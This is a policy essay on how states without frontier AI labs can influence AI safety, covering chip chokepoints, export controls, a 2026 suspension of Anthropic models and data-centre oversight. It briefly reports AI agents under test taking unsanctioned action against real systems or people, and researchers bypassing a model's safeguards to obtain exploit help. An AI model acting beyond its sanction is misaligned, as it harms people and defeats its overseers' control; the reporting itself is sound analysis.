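# What states without frontier AI labs can contribute to frontier AI safety regimes

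## Which states lack frontier labs, and what they depend on

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Nearly all of them are based in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) or China (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI). Governments elsewhere depend on models that foreign companies design, release and can withdraw, and a dangerous fault in such a model can do harm far from the country that produced it. About 190 states are non-frontier states, meaning that they have no frontier lab under their own control, and they have very different means of influencing what the labs do. The Netherlands licenses the export of machines that every maker of advanced chips needs, while a small, poor country may have little influence beyond its vote at the United Nations.

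### Where the labs and the computing power are

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, so the distribution of AI chips roughly limits where frontier labs can emerge. In the latest estimate by country, published in *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries combined.

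An older split still circulates, with about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 Paris Peace Forum memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to write, includes these figures. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, gave nearly the same numbers in June 2026. The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's figures for large clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, so they reflect the situation well over a year ago.

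China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may not be a real decline, because the two estimates count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead, and puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere estimates at perhaps a third of China's total AI compute. For Europe, the old number still seems about right. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a share of roughly 5%, and the Carnegie Endowment found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

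These shares by location do not show who uses the machines, because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, customers can rent many of the largest systems over the internet. A company in Nairobi can run its software on chips in Virginia, but it has no say over whether the service continues. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The training of frontier models is even more concentrated. In a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's model database in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute. By contrast, the World Bank put low-income countries' share of co-location data-centre capacity (space that operators rent out for other firms' servers) at under 0.1%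 in June 2025.

### Borderline cases

France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train and release their own general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies frontier states using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By published estimates as of 30 July 2026, neither Mistral nor Cohere had reached that threshold, so France and Canada count as non-frontier states. This classification could change, and training compute is only a proxy for capability. The Paris Peace Forum memo cites Mistral as evidence that clever design can bring a model close to the frontier at much lower cost.

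The United Kingdom is a non-frontier state, though it is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the strongest labs in the world, is based in London. Alphabet, a Californian company, owns the lab. Control here means the power to decide whether a model is trained, released or withdrawn, and that power lies with Alphabet and, behind it, with the US government. Parliament can regulate what happens in the London office, which has some value, but it cannot stop Alphabet from moving the lab's work elsewhere. The United Kingdom still has an unusual amount of frontier expertise for a non-frontier state.

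A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough wealth, industry, market size or diplomatic influence to affect how AI is made or used. Some writers reserve the term for advanced economies. Schwab and colleagues object that this would exclude Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies, and Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft rules contain some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample. The European Union is not a state, but it acts as a middle power because it makes trade policy and AI law for its 27 members.

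### What the other states hold

| Asset | Examples | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A position in the chip supply chain | Netherlands, South Korea | Refuse, delay or license sales of chipmaking machines or memory |
| Data centres | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | Set terms for the land, power and buildings that AI companies use |
| A large market | European Union, India | Make sales depend on safety duties |
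| Testing expertise | United Kingdom, Singapore | Examine models and share what the tests find |
| Diplomatic standing | Switzerland, France | Bring rival governments and companies to one table |
| Votes | Kenya, Nigeria | Help to carry or defeat resolutions at the United Nations |

Many middle powers belong in more than one row. Taiwan is unusual because it has the strongest position in the supply chain but almost no formal standing in the bodies where governments negotiate about AI. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), yet Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

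### What a frontier AI safety regime consists of

A frontier AI safety regime is the set of laws, standards, institutions and promises meant to keep the most capable models safe. The current regime has no single unifying treaty. Its strongest parts are two laws, the EU's AI Act, which sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and California's Senate Bill 53. It also includes the G7's Hiroshima Process, which addresses developers of the most advanced systems, and an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models and study their risks. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary arrangement under which labs and the federal government cooperate on the release of frontier models.

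Outside the United States and China, most of this structure is not legally binding. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

Governments also disagree about what such a regime is for. Catastrophic risks are those of mass-casualty misuse, such as help with biological or chemical weapons or with crippling cyberattacks, and of humans losing control over AI systems. A catastrophic-risk agreement is an agreement between states to prevent harms on this scale. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents under test took unsanctioned action against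 real systems or people. Many governments are more concerned about sexual images of children, fraud and lost jobs. Schwab and colleagues observe that much of these governments' AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through access to compute, training in skills and models that work in local languages. These aims are serious, but a government can pursue all of them without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Even the two leading laws classify risks differently, since the Californian statute's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the European one.

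### Leverage and counter-leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what another state or a company does by controlling something it wants. A state without frontier labs can use leverage in four ways. It can withhold a good, for example by refusing an export licence. It can attach conditions, such as requiring a safety assessment before admitting a model to its market. It can supply something useful, such as skilled testers or electricity, in return for a say in decisions. And it can join many other governments in endorsing rules that two rival powers have written for everyone, which gives those rules more legitimacy.

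Counter-leverage is what the other side can withhold or impose in return. If a country restricts chipmaking equipment or fines an American lab, the United States can respond with tariffs or with limits on chips, cloud services and models. The outcome depends on how soon each side could replace what it loses, how much carrying out its own threat would hurt it, and how quickly each measure takes effect. Access to a model over the internet can end within hours, while a ban on selling new chipmaking machines takes effect slowly because existing chips keep running.

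Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power strategy whose argument Schwab and colleagues present, thinks this balance is so unfavourable that most attempts to constrain frontier labs from outside are misguided. He argues that European enforcement against the labs is politically fragile, and that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats its freedom to develop AI as a strategic necessity. He thinks these states should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders. Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties for the labs, but argue that they can build the practical mechanisms around such treaties.

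### The suspension of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, counter-leverage over access to models was mostly speculative. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, with no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

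The order did not formally apply to Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit.

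The legal basis was also thin. Commerce had long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the order relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). These legal doubts were little help to governments that depend on American models, because the cut-off took effect at once and a court challenge would have taken far longer than the suspension lasted.

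On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, and Anthropic restored access to the model for a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, nineteen days after it had gone offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about misuse and compute for official testing. In its account of this settlement, Anthropic does not name any foreign government as a party.

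Europe's first responses were protests. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Rennolds (2026, *'Wake-up call'*) collected reactions from national politicians, most of them out of government or in opposition. The only serving minister, France's Benjamin Haddad, said Europe could not settle for being a market for technologies that others control. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister days earlier, complained that British researchers had been studying the model when a foreign government turned it off.

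Those researchers included government testers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) recounts that the US refused Britain's request for an exemption. The EU discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with American officials, though TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* found no US commitment to it while the suspension was still in force. The EU also had reason to feel exposed because earlier in June it had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency.

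President Emmanuel Macron came closest to making a threat when he said at the G7 summit in Evian that Europeans would not buy these companies' models if "you can just flip the switch". This appeal to market leverage is weak because European buyers have few equally capable models to turn to. The best substitutes might come from China. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 did. Others concluded that Europe needs its own models, which has since strengthened the case for plans to build one jointly.

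The suspension probably did little practical damage, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few organisations can have come to rely on it. A longer suspension of a model embedded in hospitals or banks would be much more disruptive. States with frontier labs also depend on others. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and argues that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI can work without them.

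## Control over chipmaking equipment, memory and minerals

Making an AI chip takes factories in at least half a dozen countries, and some steps have only one or two capable suppliers. These steps are called chokepoints, because one supplier can stop or slow everyone further along. Most of the chokepoints for AI chips are outside the United States and China, so they look like non-frontier states' best source of influence. This influence was partially tested between 2019 and 2024, when US officials pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Dutch gained less than their place in the supply chain would suggest.

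### From lithography machine to server

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips. Making a chip begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. The factory washes away the photoresist that the light has softened, etches the silicon underneath and repeats the process layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The Dutch company ASML sells two main types of lithography machine. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which manufacturers of the most advanced chips rely on, use light of 13.5 nanometres.

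The EUV machine is very hard to copy. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes how a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius to produce the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be reflected by mirrors with hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. The Japanese company Canon has spent years on an alternative that stamps circuits onto the wafer, but has not yet made stamps that last.

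| Scarce step | Main holder outside the US and China | Share of world supply | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | None |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Most | Nikon (Japan) |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | All | None |
| Photoresist, and machines that apply it | Several Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron | Most | A few smaller ones |
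| Fabrication of leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Most | Micron (US) |

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. AI processors use it because they work through data so quickly that with ordinary memory they would be idle much of the time. TSMC usually packages the processor and memory together, and assemblers, many of them also Taiwanese, build the packages into servers.

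Some of these positions are more secure than others. ASML has no rival in EUV, while South Korea's memory makers compete with an American company and run large factories in China that need American equipment. Taiwan has the most important factories, but it depends on the United States for its defence, so it is hard to imagine a Taiwanese government refusing chips to American companies.

### How a company's monopoly becomes a government's leverage

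The Dutch government gains leverage from ASML's monopoly only if it has the legal power to stop a sale, because the company wants to sell as many machines as it can. Governments usually exercise this power through export licences. Officials put a product on a control list, and the company must then ask permission to export it. Officials can refuse permission or grant it, with or without conditions.

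Most countries take their export control lists from international arrangements that aim to stop the spread of weapons. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why these arrangements work badly for chips. The main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds an item only when every member, including Russia, agrees. An addition can take up to three years, and the arrangement's founding document rules out controls directed against any one state.

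Governments have therefore used national powers instead. The EU cannot order its members to control chip equipment, but Article 9 of its export regulation allows each of them to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands relied on this article in 2023. In the same year, Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. A European government that wanted to attach AI safety conditions to a licence would probably also have to justify them on public security grounds, and it is unclear whether those grounds cover AI safety.

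Servicing gives a government further leverage over the buyer after a sale. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and engineers with hands-on experience, and ASML stations its own engineers alongside the machines. More than 300 of its DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A sales ban would leave these machines running, while a servicing ban would gradually reduce what they can produce. Critics warn that a servicing ban might backfire because Chinese chipmakers would take the machines apart, modify them and learn to copy them.

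### How the United States can override an ally

The US government can apply its export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad. One way is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product needs an American licence if US-made parts account for more than a certain share of it. The Commerce Department can set that share at zero for particular goods.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule goes further, because it can cover a product with no American parts if the manufacturer used American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that contains any chip of US origin, and it counted chips made with American machines as American. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip in the world, and therefore almost any modern chipmaking machine. A separate rule restricts what American citizens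 and companies may do to help China produce advanced chips, wherever the equipment comes from.

As of early 2025 no US ally had a meaningful equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, although China had given itself powers over foreign goods. ASML is particularly exposed to American pressure because its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If ASML defied an American order, it could lose parts and engineers that it could not quickly replace.

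The power has a long-term drawback for the United States, since every use of it gives foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. After the first big round of controls, an American official also told Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. So an ally's cooperation has some value to the United States over several years, even if the Commerce Department can do without it for a few months.

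### The Dutch and Japanese negotiations, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. Chinese manufacturers switched to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They made advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more waste. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way.

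US officials then wanted to block China's access to the better DUV machines too. In October 2022 they restricted exports to China of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment and asked their allies to do the same. The Dutch government was in no hurry to follow. Its China policy aimed mainly to reduce dependence on imports, and ASML earned a good deal in China and spent much of it on Dutch suppliers. Dutch officials also complained that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese firms manage without EUV. The new US controls covered those machines, at some cost to American toolmakers such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, publicly called this a "down payment".

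President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. Japan reportedly joined the deal. In June the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion machines. The regulation covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how precisely a machine places one pattern on top of the last, which matters when a factory exposes a wafer several times.

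The deal soon led to a dispute. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the newly controlled machines to China until January. Chinese customers bought heavily, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials thought the Dutch had gone back on a commitment, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. The Dutch government had not expected so many shipments either, and in January 2024 it revoked licences for two of the models.

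In October 2023, the Commerce Department used its zero-content rule to control exports of some older ASML machines, those with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, when they were going to factories for advanced chips. The Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same machines in September 2024, and the American rule stopped applying to them. The Dutch government regained the power to issue the licences by adopting the American threshold.

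American companies shared the cost, ASML had a year of very good sales, and Dutch officials kept formal control of Dutch exports. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked former senior Dutch and American officials whether the Dutch had won these things through their control of ASML, and largely concluded that they had not. The US would not have restricted its own toolmakers unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance.

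According to the interviews, the Biden administration waited so long to use its extraterritorial powers, which one official called a "pistol on the table", mainly because it wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. Some officials also worried that foreign firms would drop American components. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder and sooner.

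This is good evidence, but it comes from the recollections of a small group of people, and former American officials may understate any fear they had of the Netherlands. The Dutch government was also trying to protect a company's trade with China, and never threatened to withhold EUV machines from TSMC or Intel. The negotiations are therefore better evidence of whether a chokepoint protects its holder from pressure than of what concessions a determined holder could win. There is even less evidence on Japan. It announced its equipment controls in the same year as the Netherlands, which is consistent with American pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show what Japanese negotiators wanted or got.

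The Netherlands meets only one of the three conditions for leverage that Dylan draws from the case. The United States has no easy substitute for ASML's machines. But stopping EUV deliveries would probably hurt the Netherlands more than the United States, because it could destroy ASML's business, and the Dutch could hardly withstand retaliation in areas such as finance and defence.

That reasoning seems right for the Netherlands alone. A group that included Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be much harder to replace or punish, though most of its members depend on American military protection.

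### Allied controls in 2026

Few members of Congress now defend the Biden administration's restraint. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill that members of both parties introduced in April, would require US officials to spend up to 150 days trying to persuade allies to adopt countrywide bans on the sale and servicing of key equipment in China, with one possible extension of 90 days. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose the bans itself, on items with any American content. This threat would leave allies little room to bargain, although the sponsors describe a diplomatic agreement as the best way to align controls and the text asks officials to consider positive incentives.

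The Dutch government is resisting more openly than it did in 2023. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). China brought in nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief argues that limiting sales will only make Chinese competitors build their own machines faster.

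China has leverage too. IO+ reports that China this year adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could be unable to comply with both the sanctions and the decrees. Dutch critics also ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers when the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

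Congress has been negotiating over whether to attach the bill to its annual defence legislation. In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego called the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

Alongside this pressure, the US State Department runs a friendlier scheme called Pax Silica, which started in December 2025 with a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom as the first to join. The Netherlands, Germany and the European Commission followed at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech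 collaboration* (2026). Sjoerdsma was in Washington that week to object to the MATCH Act.

Some Indian commentators have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, though the Carnegie Endowment notes that the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. So far it has enforced nothing. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the project but finds few tangible results and acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. In November ten of its members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology from illicit transfer. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) mentions five working groups but no new trade restrictions. The ten did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which hold the two most important chokepoints.

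### What a halt in supply would do

Suppose the holders of a chokepoint acted together and stopped the supply of AI chips completely. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the total stock of chips grows at the same rate, so assume that the stock also doubles every nine months and would have continued to do so without the cutoff.

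Without a halt, the world's stock of computing power would double in nine months and quadruple in eighteen. With a halt, it would stay at today's level, minus any chips that wear out. This would slow AI development but not stop it, because frontier labs could keep training models on existing machines and their researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

A ban on new lithography machines, which the Netherlands could impose, would work much more slowly because factories would keep making chips with the machines they have. In the simplest case, where chip output stays at its present level, each month's production adds about 8% of today's stock. After eighteen months the stock would be about 2.4 times today's, compared with four times without the ban, so the world would have roughly 60% of the computing power it would otherwise have. The percentage shortfall would take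 about three years to reach the level that a complete halt in the supply of new chips would produce in eighteen months.

Even this probably overstates the effect, because better chip designs get more computing power from the same factory, and chipmakers can give AI some of the capacity they now use for phones and laptops. Cutting off servicing as well would make the ban work faster. A ban this slow would be of little use in a short dispute, but it could help enforce a long-term agreement that the main powers had already accepted.

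### Have chokepoints ever bought safety conditions?

There seems to be no public case of a state using its place in the chip supply chain to make a frontier lab test its models, report accidents or limit what it builds. The export controls of the past seven years were meant to keep advanced chips and the means of making them away from China. They may have affected safety indirectly, by slowing some developers relative to others, but nobody in the Dutch negotiations is known to have asked for a safety measure in return.

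The most recent agreement among many of the chokepoint holders, however, is a statement on AI opportunity that 35 countries signed at the June summit. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation", joint investment and wider access to compute. It uses the word "secure" but does not mention model testing or catastrophic risk.

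Part of the difficulty is practical. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to frontier labs. A safety condition on an ASML licence would have to be written into each of these contracts, and someone would have to check that the lab had kept it. Refusing machines to TSMC because of something a lab in California did would also hurt every other user of advanced chips. A condition on the chips themselves, such as requiring a feature that reports their location, would be easier to pass along.

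The other obstacle is political, because the most likely target of a safety condition is an American lab, and the US government showed in the Dutch case that it can override its allies when it cares enough. A chokepoint would be far more useful for safety if the United States wanted the same condition. This is partly why some draft treaties would use trade restrictions against countries that don't join. Supplier states would then be enforcing rules that the largest powers had agreed to.

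### Are minerals a chokepoint?

Some African leaders have suggested in speeches that their countries' minerals should give them a say in the rules for AI. Even cobalt seems to offer little leverage over chipmakers, though it looks like the strongest case because the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines well over half of the world's supply. Most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys. Chipmakers use it in extremely thin films around the copper wiring inside a chip, so they need very little and could afford to pay many times the usual price.

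The Congolese government has, in effect, tested whether restricting cobalt exports slows sales of AI chips. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October. The price of cobalt rose steeply, but AI chip sales kept growing at about the same pace. The restrictions put pressure first on the Chinese refineries that process most Congolese cobalt, and then on battery makers.

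A large share of supply does not create a chokepoint if buyers can store the material, recycle it or find it elsewhere. Before 2022, Ukraine purified roughly half of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers. Russia's invasion shut the main plants, but chipmakers kept producing by using stocks, recycling and new suppliers. Every EUV machine needs tin to make light, but this gives tin-mining countries no influence over ASML because anyone can buy tin.

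When minerals give a country leverage, it usually comes from refining them. China dominates the processing of gallium and rare earths and has restricted exports of both, but it has frontier labs. Pax Silica members have a strong interest in developing other sources, and some, such as Kazakhstan and Argentina, may gain mines, refineries and investment as a result. Refineries take years to build, so a country that processed a scarce material for several chipmaking nations would have a better bargaining position than one that exported ore. It would still be bargaining with the whole electronics industry, and cutting off supply would hurt phone and car makers as well as frontier labs.

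## Hosting data centres

AI chips need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and companies increasingly look abroad for all three. A government that hosts a data centre gets its influence from planning law, the electricity grid and the power to send in inspectors, so it doesn't need a rare technology like ASML's. But many countries can offer land and electricity, and several are competing to do so, which weakens the host's position.

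### What a host government controls

A developer needs a site, building permits and a grid connection before it can open a data centre. In most countries, a public body or a regulated utility can refuse these or attach conditions. Electricity usually gives the host state the most leverage. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi could, at full size, use power equal to a quarter of current demand in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). No company can draw that much without the state's agreement.

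Once the site is running, the host state has jurisdiction over the building and the people who work there. If the law allows it, officials can enter, count the servers and order the operator to hand over records. How much they learn depends on whose records they get. A data centre landlord knows the tenant's name and power use. A cloud provider also knows which customer rented which chips, and for how long. Normally only the customer knows whether the chips were used to train a new model or run an existing one. However, weeks of steady work by tens of thousands of linked chips strongly suggest training.

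Host governments usually gain leverage once a foreign company has paid for a mine or an oil well, because the company can't move it, but this is less true of data centres. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus costs $30 billion, but its chips will lose much of their value within a few years, and replacements have to come from abroad. A government that seized the site would get ageing machines without the engineers or a supply of new chips.

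### What one site can do

Announced capacity is much larger than operating capacity. The UAE has the most operating data-centre capacity in the Gulf, at 476 megawatts (MW), according to Al Bayan's *UAE leads the Gulf in data-centre capacity with 476 megawatts* (2026, in Arabic). The Abu Dhabi campus would add 5,000 MW, with the first 200 MW due this year. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials expect to spread later phases across the country and put some facilities underground, after Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

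The state-backed company Humain plans more than 6,000 MW of data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia and says the war has not delayed its plans, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data-centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026, in Arabic).

The figure for Malaysia, a developing country, is even larger, with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW for 117 data centres (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Actual demand may be lower. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, so some may not be running yet. One industry source also told Mustaffa that operators sign up for more electricity than they need to lock in the price.

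A simple calculation shows what a fraction of this capacity could do. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This run would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 after 29 days and finish at about three times that threshold. A chip of this speed is roughly equivalent to Nvidia's H100, from 2022. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the cluster would draw around 140 MW. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be enough to power it, even with chips several years old. A single host that ignored a safety regime could therefore leave a serious gap in it.

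It is less certain whether labs will train their best models in such places. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues that the United States should keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, and supply less powerful computing elsewhere. Under that policy, data centres in most host countries would mainly run finished models. A lab could also split a training run between several countries so that each host's share falls below the threshold.

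### What a host could require

The simplest duty would be for operators of large clusters to register them with the government, stating where each one is, who owns it and how many chips of each type it holds. Officials could check this information against power use and customs records. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance, but the rule is meant to improve efficiency, and the reports do not show how many AI chips a site has.

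In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that developers first notify the government of a planned large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval. To catch undeclared runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with something else will answer late, so the auditor learns that it is in use but not what it is computing. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about very large models, but this duty applies because they sell in Europe, wherever they train the models.

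Customer checks would work much as they do in banking. The operator would have to find out which company is renting the chips and who ultimately owns it, since a subsidiary in Singapore may belong to a parent in Beijing. This is the only one of the five duties that Malaysia clearly imposes in some form, and its version is much narrower than a general duty to know every large customer. In November its government directed that operators not host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist.

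Inspections would let officials check what operators had told them. Labs would worry about trade secrets, so Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features. Even this could take a long time to negotiate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, agreed its model inspection arrangement thirteen years after its founding.

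The last duty would be to shut down a cluster, or one customer's work on it, when an authorised body ordered it. The law would have to settle in advance who could give the order and how quickly the operator must obey. It would also have to protect other customers, because cutting the power to a whole building might take a hospital's records offline. A shutdown can stop a training run but doesn't affect copies of the model that the lab has already stored elsewhere.

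No state without a frontier lab appears to require data centres to complete AI-specific registration, report on the training they host, allow safety inspections of their clusters or shut down on request. Governments have general powers over buildings and electricity that they could use in an emergency, but officials who had never practised using them on an AI cluster would probably be slow.

### The haven problem

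If one country adopted all five duties, a lab that disliked them could rent chips in a neighbouring country. Belfield compares a "compute haven", a place outside a regime's rules to which restricted AI work can move, to a tax haven. The work is unusually easy to move because only the chips need to be in the haven.

Developers have already moved data centre construction in response to much milder rules. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much land and power, so developers built in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead.

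Johor then became a place where Chinese companies could get around American export controls. They could not import the best Nvidia chips, so some rented them in South-east Asia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. The purpose was to get chips, and there is no sign that Alibaba was avoiding a safety rule, but a lab could use the same arrangement to avoid one.

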